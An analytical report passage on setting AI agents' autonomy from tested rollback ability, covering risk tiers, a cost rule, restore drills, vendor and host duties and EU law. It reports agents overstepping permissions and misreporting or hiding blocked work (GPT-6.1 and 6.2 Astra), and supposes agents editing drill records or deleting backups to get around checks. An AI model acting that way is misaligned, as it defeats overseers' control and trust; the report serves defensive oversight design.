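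Strictly speaking, a software update resets the count for fidelity to zero. Few deployers will take away an agent's freedom for two months after every small update, and they don't have to if the first few drills afterwards go well. But they should then say that they are relying partly on their own judgement, instead of still quoting the 95%. A major update deserves more caution. GitLab's exports may well have worked until the database moved to version 9.6. If so, a single drill the morning after the move would have found the fault, which no number of clean drills before it could have done.

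## Setting the level of autonomy from what can be restored

Drills show a deployer how reliably a restore works, but the deployer must still decide how much freedom that reliability justifies. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this. They mostly agree that a person should approve any irreversible action, but they disagree about how much the ability to undo an action should count in favour of allowing it.

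### Reversibility as the leading criterion

AI models now write software, defend it against attackers and test it for weaknesses. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five criteria for deciding which of these actions a model may take alone:

- Consequence is how much harm a wrong action would do.
- Reversibility is whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly.
- Time-criticality is how urgent the decision is compared with the time a competent person needs to review it.
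- Verifiability is whether something independent of the model can check the result.
- Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker can influence what the model acts on.

Ghanem calls reversibility the most important of the five criteria because it "converts an error into a cost". The criteria set the highest level of autonomy an action may have.

| Highest level | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
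| Full autonomy: people learn of the action afterwards, if at all | Undo is automatic and fast, the possible harm is small, an independent check exists and attackers have little influence | Removing duplicate security alerts |
| Bounded autonomy: the model acts within limits that a person set in advance | The action is easy to undo or to check, and there is no time for review. An action that misses only one condition for full autonomy also qualifies | Blocking a suspicious network address, with a block that expires by itself |
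| Approval of each action | The possible harm is serious or undo is difficult, and there is time for review | Merging code that controls logins |
| Advice only | No independent check exists, and the possible harm is serious or attackers could influence the input | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |

A tested rollback can move an action up a level of autonomy. For example, a model may cut a live server off from the network without approval, within preset limits, if someone has tested automatic restoration. Otherwise, a person has to approve each case, even though the model and the action are the same.

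The table is less strict about reversibility than Ghanem's emphasis on it suggests. An action that nobody can undo, but that meets every other condition for full autonomy, qualifies for bounded autonomy because it misses only one condition. It also fits the row for approval. Ghanem says elsewhere that actions within preset limits should be reversible, so approval seems the better reading. The paper is a proposal without experiments, and it leaves each deployer to decide what counts as low or high.

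### Reversibility as one factor among several

Waghmare and Sufi also give each class a default policy. The agent may take R0 actions freely and R1 actions if it notifies the user afterwards. It asks before an R2 action unless a pre-approved budget covers it, and before every R3 action. It never takes an R4 action by itself, though a person can authorise one.

Waghmare and Sufi see this policy as addressing only one of several questions, because the deployer must judge severity and authority separately. For example, an agent that changes a dose in a hospital's records may be able to restore the old value exactly, but a nurse could give a patient the wrong dose before it does.

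*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades actions by reversibility and consequence together, in twelve classes that run from reading data to creating further agents. Each agent gets a list of permitted classes and a list of prohibited ones. Drafting an email for a person counts as fully reversible, while notifying a customer is considered hard to reverse. Creating further agents is in the top class because it amplifies what an agent can do, a reason largely unrelated to reversibility.

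Waghmare and Sufi also warn that the existence of an undo command doesn't justify autonomy. In their tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text from a rich-text editor was lost in all three. A harness that treated closing a tab as reversible everywhere would sometimes lose the user's work.

### Reversibility as a property of the available actions

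*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes an agent's agency, meaning what it can do, from how much it does without a person. The paper places reversibility under agency. Whether an action can be reversed depends on the tool and how practical a rollback is, not on who authorises the action. For example, a manager's approval doesn't make a payment easier to reverse.

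They divide agency into five levels. At the first, a model works only with text that someone gives it. At the second, it can use safe local tools, and at the third, it can read outside sources. At the fourth, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as creating a pending case note that a caseworker can amend. At the fifth, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as submitting an official filing that only a formal appeal can reverse.

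Safin and Balta argue that an agent with more autonomy should usually have less agency, because people have fewer chances to correct its mistakes. An agent that only reads new laws and writes briefings can therefore run unattended, while one that updates official records should wait for a person's command. They sketch this relationship but don't measure it.

Their approach suggests changing the tools before deciding which actions need approval. If a caseworker has to approve 200 filings a day, the deployer could give the agent a tool that only creates drafts and let it use the tool freely. Someone still has to submit the filings, but the agent can't submit a wrong one by mistake.

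Relying on a backup to class an action as reversible is risky. If someone later shortens how long the backup is kept, the deployer's list may still show the action as reversible. It seems safer to class the action as if there were no backup, and to give the agent extra freedom only while recent drills show that the action can be undone.

### A rule for when to ask

None of these schemes puts a number on the choice between asking beforehand and undoing afterwards. A simple calculation can, using six quantities:

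- *p* is the chance that an action is a mistake.
- *d* is the share of mistakes that a reviewer catches.
- *q* is the chance that a rollback works in time.
- *L* is the loss if the rollback doesn't work.
- *c* is the cost of a successful restore, including any harm before it finishes.
- *a* is the cost of asking, mostly the reviewer's time.

If a mistake goes through, it costs *L* with probability 1 − *q* and *c* with probability *q*. Its average cost is therefore (1 − *q*)*L* + *qc*. Asking prevents this cost only if the action is a mistake and the reviewer catches it, which has a probability of *d* × *p*. Asking is worthwhile when

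*d* × *p* × [(1 − *q*)*L* + *qc*] > *a*

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent updates business customers' accounts and gets two in a thousand wrong. A reviewer catches half of the mistakes. A permanent mistake costs $50,000, a restore costs $200, and each question to the reviewer costs $1, or roughly a minute of their time.

| Chance that rollback works in time | Value of asking | Largest possible loss at which asking isn't worth $1 |
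|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | $1,000 |
| 0.95 | $2.69 | $16,200 |
| 0.99 | $0.70 | $80,200 |

With no rollback, a $1 question prevents $50 of damage on average, so the agent should ask every time. With a rollback that works 99% of the time, the question costs more than it saves. Asking breaks even when *q*, the probability that the rollback works, is about 0.984.

Few deployers can show that their rollback is that reliable. A deployer would need 186 clean restore drills in a row to claim 0.984 with 95% confidence, and drills don't test whether anyone will notice a real mistake in time. With 59 clean drills, a deployer can claim at most 0.95, and asking is still worthwhile at that level if $50,000 is at stake. But that deployer could let the agent act alone on accounts where a mistake would cost no more than $16,200, as the last column shows.

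The rule compares asking a reviewer with not asking, so it doesn't show whether the agent should take the action at all. With no rollback, the average loss is $100 per action without a reviewer and $50 with one. If the update saves the company only a few dollars of work, the agent shouldn't make it, even with a reviewer.

### Capping the total loss

A risk that is acceptable for one action can be unacceptable for thousands. Suppose *q* is 0.99, so the agent doesn't ask, and it makes 10,000 updates a day. About 20 will be wrong, and one in a hundred of those will be permanent. The company therefore loses $50,000 every five days on average.

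Asking reviewers about every update wouldn't solve the problem. They would catch only half of the mistakes, so a permanent loss would still occur every ten days, and at a minute per question, reviewing would take about 167 hours of work a day.

The average also doesn't show when the losses occur. If restores fail for reasons particular to each account, the losses are spread over the year. But if the whole backup system is broken on one day in a hundred, the company can't undo any of that day's 20 mistakes and loses $1 million at once. Mistakes can cluster too, because an agent that misunderstands an instruction may repeat the error on every account it handles.

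A deployer therefore needs a cap on total loss as well as a rule for single actions. One way to cap the loss is to limit the number of actions. If the company can accept one permanent mistake every 90 days on average, the agent may make about 555 updates a day.

A cap on the amount at risk is better because it doesn't depend on estimates of *p* and *q*. If an agent may refund at most $2,000 a day in total, the shop can't lose more than that in daily refunds, even if every one is wrong. Similarly, Ghanem lets a model block network addresses by itself only with a rate limit. The payment service or the harness should enforce the cap, where the agent can't change it. The cap should also cover all agents that share a budget, because otherwise ten agents could each refund $2,000 a day.

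### Leaks and other effects that nobody can undo

One objection to tying autonomy to reversibility is that backups can't undo some of the worst mistakes, such as leaking secrets. Leaks occurred in 17% of the cases that Zhong and colleagues studied. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers. Reversing external effects such as payments is rarer still.

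The objection is correct, but the rule already accounts for it. Backups cannot undo a leak, so *q* is 0 and the value of asking is *d* × *p* × *L*. Good snapshots are therefore no reason to give more freedom to an agent that only emails customers. The deployer can lower the risk by keeping secrets out of the agent's reach and limiting where it can send data, which also reduces the number of messages someone has to approve.

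### Prevention before repair

Critics can also argue that deployers should prevent mistakes instead of planning to repair them. Narrow permissions should indeed come first. If PocketOS's token had only allowed changes to web domains, nobody would have needed a restore.

But an agent needs some power to change things to be useful, and checks on how it uses that power are imperfect. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, tested software that pauses an agent when required information is missing, when the agent can't confirm the state of the system, or when it lacks authority for the next step. In 144 scenarios with seven model families, the software blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. Usability on authorised tasks was 75% to 92%, so the software also hindered some legitimate work.

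About one hazardous action in ten still got past the check. If a rollback then worked 95% of the time, about one hazardous action in 200 would do permanent damage. This assumes the two safeguards fail independently, but an agent that finds an administrator's login could use it both to get around the check and to delete the backup.

### Carelessness

People might take more risks if they know they can undo a mistake. No study seems to have tested this directly with agents, and the closest evidence concerns automation in general. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which both experts and beginners became less vigilant when a system was usually right, and training didn't reliably prevent it. In another study Ghanem cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Neither result shows that being able to undo mistakes has the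 same effect.

In the account example, a mistake costs $50,000 without a rollback and $698 on average with one that works 99% of the time. Carelessness would cancel out the benefit only if it made mistakes about 72 times as common, or about 19 times as common with a rollback that works 95% of the time.

A greater danger is that people stop maintaining the rollback. A deployer who hasn't needed a restore for a year may skip the drills, and *q* can then fall without anyone noticing. Counting how often people use the rollback would help. If the number rises while the workload stays the same, the agent or its users may be getting careless, and the deployer should reduce the agent's freedom until they know why.

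### Approvals that nobody reads

If users approve almost everything, requiring approval may not protect anyone. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. If *d* in the account example were 0.136 instead of 0.5, asking would stop being worthwhile at a *q* of about 0.93 instead of 0.984.

Without a rollback, the average loss per update would be $100 with no reviewer and about $86 with a poor one. Since approval prevents so little of the loss, a deployer with poor reviewers and no rollback should build a rollback or withdraw the permission rather than give the agent more freedom.

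Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that constant approval requests lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. They recommend focusing people's attention on consequential changes that are hard to reverse, highly uncertain cases, and actions that affect people other than the user. Tying approval to reversibility partly achieves this by removing requests about changes that anyone could undo.

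The deployer can measure *d* by planting mistakes among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. Ghanem also suggests having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's recommendation. At high volumes, Ghanem expects reviewers to catch more mistakes by checking a sample of completed actions than by approving every action, but presents this as a hypothesis to test. Checking completed actions could work only if they are reversible, because a reviewer who finds a mistake has to be able to repair it.

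An automatic checker is another option. Anthropic's checker blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and fatigue doesn't affect it. If it also caught 89% of ordinary mistakes, it would save about $1.24 per update in the account example, even when rollback works 99% of the time. That is probably much more than the checker costs to run.

### Better models

Models are making fewer mistakes, and perhaps they will soon make so few that undo becomes unnecessary. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model, reports that the model is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including unauthorised transactions and data loss, in realistic browsing and workplace tests.

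The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse in some ways, and OpenAI cancelled its October release (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). The model pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe, and wasn't always honest about what it had done. OpenAI caught these problems before release, but they show that a newer model isn't always safer. A deployer who had reduced their backups after GPT-6 Astra would have been relying on the next update to be at least as careful.

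In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, a behavior OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "blocker deception". A user who isn't told about a problem may discover it only after the undo window has closed. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the earlier model's system card, raises a similar worry about a model that misbehaves less often but hides it better.

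These tests measure how well models avoid damage, not how well they reverse their own changes. An agent that is careful with other people's files could still erase a colleague's later edits while undoing its own.

People may also give agents more power as models improve. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model as the company's best-aligned at the time but also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong, its methods are harder to follow, and people are tempted to supervise it less. If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes per action but performs a hundred times as many actions, its owner has ten times as many mistakes to repair.

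The rule also shows how good a model would have to be. If the agent in the account example made ten times fewer mistakes, asking would stop being worthwhile at a *q* of about 0.80 instead of 0.984, which is much easier to reach but still requires a working rollback. To act alone with no rollback, the agent could make at most one mistake in 25,000 updates, fifty times fewer than in the original example. At that rate, a company with 10,000 updates a day would still lose $50,000 every two and a half days on average.

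### Products that ask before irreversible actions

Some agents already treat irreversible actions differently. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its developers mark each kind of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent asks the user before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls a page without asking because scrolling never is. Clicking a button may be irreversible, since the button could open a menu or place an order, so a language model decides whether the user needs to approve the click.

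This handles buttons more sensibly than a fixed list could, but the markings describe only the action, so they would be the same on a computer with hourly backups as on one with none. Claude Code's automatic checker comes closer to considering what can actually be restored when it inspects the state of Git before a command that could discard work.

A research system for company security teams goes further on paper. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, describe three tiers:

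| Tier | Example | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reading security logs | Nobody |
| Reversible containment | Quarantining an inbox | A second AI agent |
| Irreversible changes | Disconnecting a computer from the network | A person |

The system must also write a rollback script for every action it proposes, so that a person can reverse the action with one click. This requirement is useful because a failure to write the script shows, before the action is taken, that it may be irreversible. But a script can't recover wiped data, and the tests covered detection and speed, not whether the scripts worked. Vallabhaneni and colleagues also contradict themselves about the middle tier, saying that reversible containment runs automatically but also that the system can't change any infrastructure until a person clicks a final approval.

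Their classification also differs from Ghanem's. They treat disconnecting a computer as irreversible, while Ghanem would let a model isolate a server by itself if someone had tested the automatic restoration. Ghanem's approach seems better here, because reconnecting a computer may be easy in one company and take hours in another.

OpenAI's dots are always-on agents with their own computers. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users can set their own rules for what a dot may do, and a separate check takes place before it acts. This check can reduce the number of mistakes, but it doesn't make any of them easier to repair.

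Public descriptions of agents seldom explain how to recover from a mistake. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers and other documents, chosen for their unusual detail. Only two clearly showed recovery, six clearly showed the points at which a person or policy could stop the agent, and 40 clearly showed how the agent used its tools. Some products may have recovery features that their makers haven't described, but a deployer can't base an autonomy level on a feature they don't know about.

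### From rollback capacity to an autonomy level

The table below is a starting point for deployers. It covers actions that change something or send something out, and uses the user roles from Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy. Each row applies to a kind of action rather than a whole agent, so the same agent may edit files without approval but need it for every email.

| What the deployer can restore | What the agent may do | User's role | When to lower the level |
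|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the action changes, automatically, from copies the agent can't reach, with enough clean drills for the loss at stake | Act alone up to a loss cap, while a person checks a sample | Observer | A drill fails or is overdue, or the agent reaches the cap |
| Everything, but a person has to carry out the restore | Make small changes and report them, but ask before large ones | Approver | Restores take longer than planned, or nobody who can do one is available |
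| An acceptable substitute, such as a cancelled booking | Act within a fixed budget | Approver | A compensating action fails, or the outside service changes its terms |
| Perhaps something, but nobody has tested the copy or the agent can delete it | Work in a sandbox until a person commits the result | Approver | The agent can get around the sandbox |
| Nothing, or an outsider receives the result | Prepare the action and wait for a person to approve it | Approver | Reviewers miss planted mistakes, in which case a person should take the action themselves |

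The deployer should choose a lower level of autonomy than the table gives if a mistake could hurt someone before the restore finishes, or if attackers can influence what the agent reads. The hospital agent should ask before changing a dose even if its records are in the top row. If the deployer can't give the agent separate permissions for two kinds of action, both should get the lower of their two levels.

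Some reasons to lower an agent's level of autonomy are temporary. When GitLab's engineers wiped their second database server to copy the data to it again, they had one fewer copy to fall back on until the copying finished. An agent with access to the live server in that situation should have to ask before every change, and could return to its usual level once the second copy is restored.

People may forget to lower the level of autonomy when a drill is overdue, so the harness should do it for them. At the start of each session, it could look up the date of the last successful drill and require approval for every change if that date is more than a week old. The record of drills has to be somewhere the agent can't edit, or the agent could update the date itself to finish its task.

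## Who should verify that a rollback works

A harness that looks up the last successful drill relies on whoever ran the drill and recorded the result. That would usually be the deployer's staff, who want the agent to keep working and may be slow to report a failure. The vendor, the host or an outside auditor could check instead, but each sees only part of what a rollback depends on.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
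|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its own data and backups, and which mistakes would hurt it most | The agent's credentials, the backup schedule and the autonomy level |
| Vendor | How the harness saves and restores files, and failures at many customers | The harness and its default settings |
| Host | Where the copies are and what each kind of deletion does to them | Deletion delays, storage times and the kinds of token on offer |
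| Auditor or insurer | Whatever the deployer shows it, and how other clients do the same job | The conditions for a certificate or a policy |

### Deployers know their data but switch off protections

A deployer who restores real data tests the whole restore process at once. Suppose the harness or backup program saves a good copy 99% of the time, the host still has that copy 99% of the time, and the restored data works with the deployer's software 95% of the time. If these failures are independent, the whole restore works 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 93%, of the time. Certificates from the vendor and the host would cover only the first two steps and miss the third, which fails most often in this example.

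Vendors also can't test every combination of systems that their customers use. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), advice from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the drug company MSD handles this. MSD assumes that vendors have tested their agents on their own platforms but perhaps not on actions that cross between platforms, so by default it keeps each vendor's agent inside that vendor's platform.

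The main argument against relying on deployers is that they turn off protections that get in their way. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox was a poor fit for the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate jobs, such as running a project's tests, while others left files inside them unprotected. When a sandbox blocks a command, some harnesses offer to run it again outside, and repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox altogether. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Deployers who bypass such protections may well skip an inconvenient restore drill too.

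Even careful people can be wrong about a system they set up themselves. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Trying to open an outside web page from each test environment might have exposed the error beforehand. A deployer who assumes that an agent's account can't delete the backups could be making a similar mistake.

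### Vendors can find rare faults

A vendor can discover faults that a single deployer would almost never see. Suppose a fault in the harness causes one restore in a thousand to fail. A deployer who runs a drill every week has only about a 5% chance of seeing it in a year. If a thousand customers run weekly drills and send the results to the vendor, the vendor should see about one failure a week and can then fix the harness for everyone.

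The vendor also chooses the default settings, which many users never change. Zhong and colleagues compared the defaults of six coding agents in 2026. The two file columns in the table below cover only the agents' built-in file tools, because shell commands can bypass the rules on those tools.

| Product | Changing project files | Using files outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
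| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Optional |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses changes | On, but can offer to rerun a blocked command outside |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, but can offer to rerun a blocked command outside |
| Copilot in VS Code | Asks | Refuses | Optional |

Codex and Cursor let the agent change project files freely but turn on a sandbox for shell commands. OpenCode allows the same changes without a sandbox. The row for Claude Code is probably out of date because Anthropic made its automatic checker the default in August 2026, so the user no longer has to answer most requests. The other products could also change with their next updates, so a deployer should check the installed version.

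According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy asks for approval before editing files or running shell commands. By default, approval to edit files expires at the end of the session, but approval of a shell command is permanent for that project or command, though CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious. A shell command can do everything a file edit can and more, so it would make more sense for approval for shell commands to expire first.

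These defaults help prevent mistakes, but they don't show whether anyone could repair one. Gemini CLI asks before changing a file but leaves checkpoints off by default. A vendor could truthfully certify that its checkpoints restore every file edit, but that wouldn't help a deployer who lost a database. Vendors also have a commercial reason to present their safeguards favourably, because customers like agents that interrupt them less.

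Some vendors announce improvements after a customer loses data, as Replit did for its databases and rollback. Such changes can protect thousands of customers who would never have thought to ask for them. But customers who rely on the improved rollback should still test it, because an announcement doesn't prove that it works.

### Hosts control deletion

A host knows what happens to a backup when someone deletes the disk it belongs to. It can also keep copies that no customer's credentials can reach, as Railway did in the PocketOS case. Because it already has the copies and spare servers, it could run restore tests for customers who don't know how.

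However, a host can't easily tell whether the restored data is right, because a backup made after a mistake can restore perfectly with the mistake still in it.

A host can also misdescribe its own rules, as Railway's conflicting statements about its 48-hour window suggest. A customer can test this in a few minutes by creating a disposable volume, deleting it through the API and trying to restore it.

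### Auditors and insurers

An outside auditor has less reason to overlook a failure and has seen how other companies fail. In a case that IMDA describes, the property developer CDL wanted to know whether employees could use its agent to get information that their own accounts didn't allow them to see. The consultancy Knovel Engineering logged in through seven accounts with different access rights and asked the agent indirect questions about other parts of the business. For example, an employee with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's revenue. An auditor could test the protection of backups similarly, by logging in as the agent and trying to delete one.

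An audit shows only whether the backups worked on one day. If an auditor comes once a year and the backups can break on any day, a fault will go unnoticed for six months on average. A weekly test would reduce that to three and a half days. An audit also costs more than an automatic test, and the auditor may have to see confidential data to check whether it was restored correctly.

Insurers have a financial reason to care whether a restore works. Those that cover cyberattacks commonly ask applicants whether they protect and test their backups. Insurers could also charge less if a company submits its drill records, or refuse to cover losses that an agent causes while a drill is overdue.

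But insurers often rely on the applicant's answers until there is a claim. In *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022), an insurer asked a US court to cancel a policy because the customer had overstated its login protection, which the insurer discovered only after a ransomware attack. A similar dispute over untested backups could leave a deployer without its data or the insurance money.

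### What the law requires

The clearest legal duty to test restores applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union. Article 12 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires them to test their backup and restore procedures periodically, according to the copy on Springlex. When they restore data with their own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the source system. The Art of Service's *DORA-Art.12*, a summary on a compliance website, adds that firms must set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function and check the data after a recovery. Elastio's *DORA What CISOs Must Prove About Recovery in 2026* describes a separate duty, in Article 11, to test at least once a year.

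Some details of the law remain unclear. *DORA038*, a published question to EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, concerns whether the "source" is the live system or the place that holds the backups. EIOPA first notes in its answer that the term has no definition.

DORA covers AI agents only by implication. A bank has to be able to restore its customer database whether an agent, an employee or an attacker damaged it. But a bank could meet the law's minimum of yearly testing and still let an agent keep working for eleven months after the backups stopped.

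The EU's AI Act deals with AI directly, but the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems. An agent that selects job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that tidies a shop's order database probably would not. The Act divides responsibility between the deployer and the "provider", which is roughly what this report calls the vendor.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can stop it safely and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. A person can easily reverse a recommendation to reject an applicant by deciding otherwise, but reversing a deletion takes a recovery copy, which the article doesn't mention. The Commission's *Article 15* says that measures to make a system robust "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so backups are only one option.

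The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it becomes a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the provider's instructions included a monthly restore test, deployers would presumably be legally required to run it.

None of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the law lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. EU lawmakers postponed the duties in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

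### What official advice recommends

Singapore's voluntary framework, which IMDA released in January 2026 and revised in May and June, lists reversibility among the factors that determine an agent's risk. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data or making payments. It leaves deployers accountable for what their agents do, even if they bought those agents from a vendor, and advises them to define each party's responsibilities in the contract. A deployer could use that contract to require the vendor to give notice before changing its checkpoints.

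One of the framework's case studies shows what can happen when a deployer alone judges what is reversible. Dayos, a software company, uses an agent to answer internal IT requests. Dayos classed 60% of these requests, including password resets and access requests, as fully reversible, so the agent handles them without an engineer. A reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it again two weeks later won't undo what the impostor has read. Waghmare and Sufi put access changes in R3, their class for actions that are hard to recover from, and that seems right here.

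The most detailed government advice on agent security is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. Each chapter lists its main readers, which makes it easier to see who should do what.

| Main readers | What the agencies recommend |
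|---|---|
| Developers | Let people interrupt a task while it runs and reverse it afterwards |
| Developers and vendors | Build in a way to return to an earlier version if the agent behaves unpredictably |
| Vendors and operators | Class actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, test how to recover from a compromised agent, and arrange regular outside reviews |

"Operators" here are roughly what this report calls deployers. The advice to vendors is about returning the agent to known good behaviour, which wouldn't restore a file it had deleted. The advice on recovery is closer to testing a rollback, but a company could rehearse shutting down a compromised agent without restoring its data. The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, but many deployers already ignore this advice.

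The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2024, includes creating, protecting, maintaining and testing backups among the results that any organisation should aim for. It is advice rather than law, like Singapore's framework, and it covers agents only by implication.

A deployer who followed all this advice would end up with tested backups and a list of irreversible actions. But none of these texts seems to make an agent's autonomy depend on a recent restore.

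### Dividing the work

Since no single party can check everything, each could vouch for the part it controls:

- The vendor tests the rollback in every new version of its harness, and publishes the test along with a list of what the rollback misses.
- The host states, for every way of deleting something, how long it stays recoverable and whether its backups disappear with it.
- The deployer restores its own data and checks the result.
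- The harness allows the agent to act without approval only while a recent successful restore is on record.

Publishing the vendor's test matters because customers could then run it themselves. The host's statement should separately cover the dashboard, command line, API and commands run inside a database, because customers have lost data by assuming the same rule applied to all of them.

The restore program should write the record, which should list the system, the amount of data, the age of the copy and the agent credentials that the deployer tested. The record should expire after a week, or sooner if something relevant changes. For example, if a shop passes a restore drill on Monday and the host shortens its deletion window on Wednesday, the record expires on Wednesday. The agent then has to ask before making changes until the shop has checked that the new window is long enough.

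The harness is the weak point because a user can start it with permission checks off or switch to a different one. Controlling the agent's credentials as well would be safer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend giving an agent credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them. A login service could check the restore record before issuing a database login that lasts one day. If the record had expired, the agent would get a read-only login, whichever harness it used. A person could still approve individual changes and have a separate program carry them out.

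The same should happen if the login service can't reach the record. IMDA similarly recommends refusing an action by default when the approval system fails. A valid record should free the agent to make only changes that the restore can undo.

Vendors and hosts may not want to publish promises about restores, since they could be liable when one fails. Large customers could require these promises in their contracts, and small customers, who can't, would benefit if vendors and hosts published the same promises for everyone.

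### A one-person firm

Suppose a freelance web developer uses an agent to maintain a client's 5 GB database. Setting up an automatic nightly restore takes a day, and looking after it takes half an hour a month. If the developer's time is worth $60 an hour and the extra server and storage cost $5 a month, the arrangement costs $900 in the first year and $420 in later years.

If each approval takes a minute, it costs $1 of the developer's time. The arrangement pays for itself in the first year if it saves 900 approvals, or about four per working day. A developer whose agent would otherwise ask 20 times a day recovers the cost in nine weeks. One who uses the agent for an afternoon a week and answers ten questions each time would save only about $500 a year, and could reasonably keep answering them. The restore test may still be worth the money, because it also helps when people delete databases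 by mistake.

The developer could easily cheat by changing the date on the record, since nobody else has to see it. This matters less than it would in a large company, because the developer would bear much of the loss. The more likely problem is forgetting, and an automatic check deals with that. But the client could lose data too, and would be wise to ask for the latest record before letting an agent change anything.

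A host could make this much easier by offering the restore test as a service. It would restore last night's copy to a spare server, confirm that the database starts, count the records and write the result where neither the developer nor the agent could change it. The developer would then only have to open the restored site and check that the latest orders were there.

### A bank

Suppose a bank in the EU has 40 databases that agents can change. Restoring each one weekly would mean 2,080 restores a year. If each took 15 minutes of staff time at $100 an hour, the staff cost would be $52,000 a year, plus the cost of servers. But the bank needs weekly restores only for databases that agents can change without approval. If there are ten of those, the staff cost falls to $13,000, and the other 30 can stay on the schedule that DORA requires.

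Some of the bank's agents, such as one that decides who gets a loan, may also count as high-risk under the AI Act. The bank won't need a second monitoring system for them, because under Article 26 financial institutions fulfil the duty to monitor by following the governance rules in financial law.

Cheating is a more serious problem here than at the one-person firm, because the people who run the agent may not be the ones who suffer if a restore fails. If a drill is overdue at the end of a quarter, a manager may press staff to restore one small table and record it as the whole database, or to copy last week's result. The team that runs the agent should therefore not be able to write or edit the drill record.

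An auditor can look for false records by checking the host's logs for the traces a real restore leaves, such as a server starting and a known amount of data being copied. With ten databases, the bank produces 520 records a year. If 5% of them were false, an auditor who checked 59 at random would have at least a 95% chance of finding one. If the bank runs its own servers, the logs should come from a department that doesn't depend on the agents.

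The bank will sometimes need an exception, for example when the restore program fails while the agent is doing urgent work. Someone outside the agent's team should approve each exception by name, for one database and one day. The auditor should also count these exceptions, because a team that renews the same one every day has in effect switched off the check.
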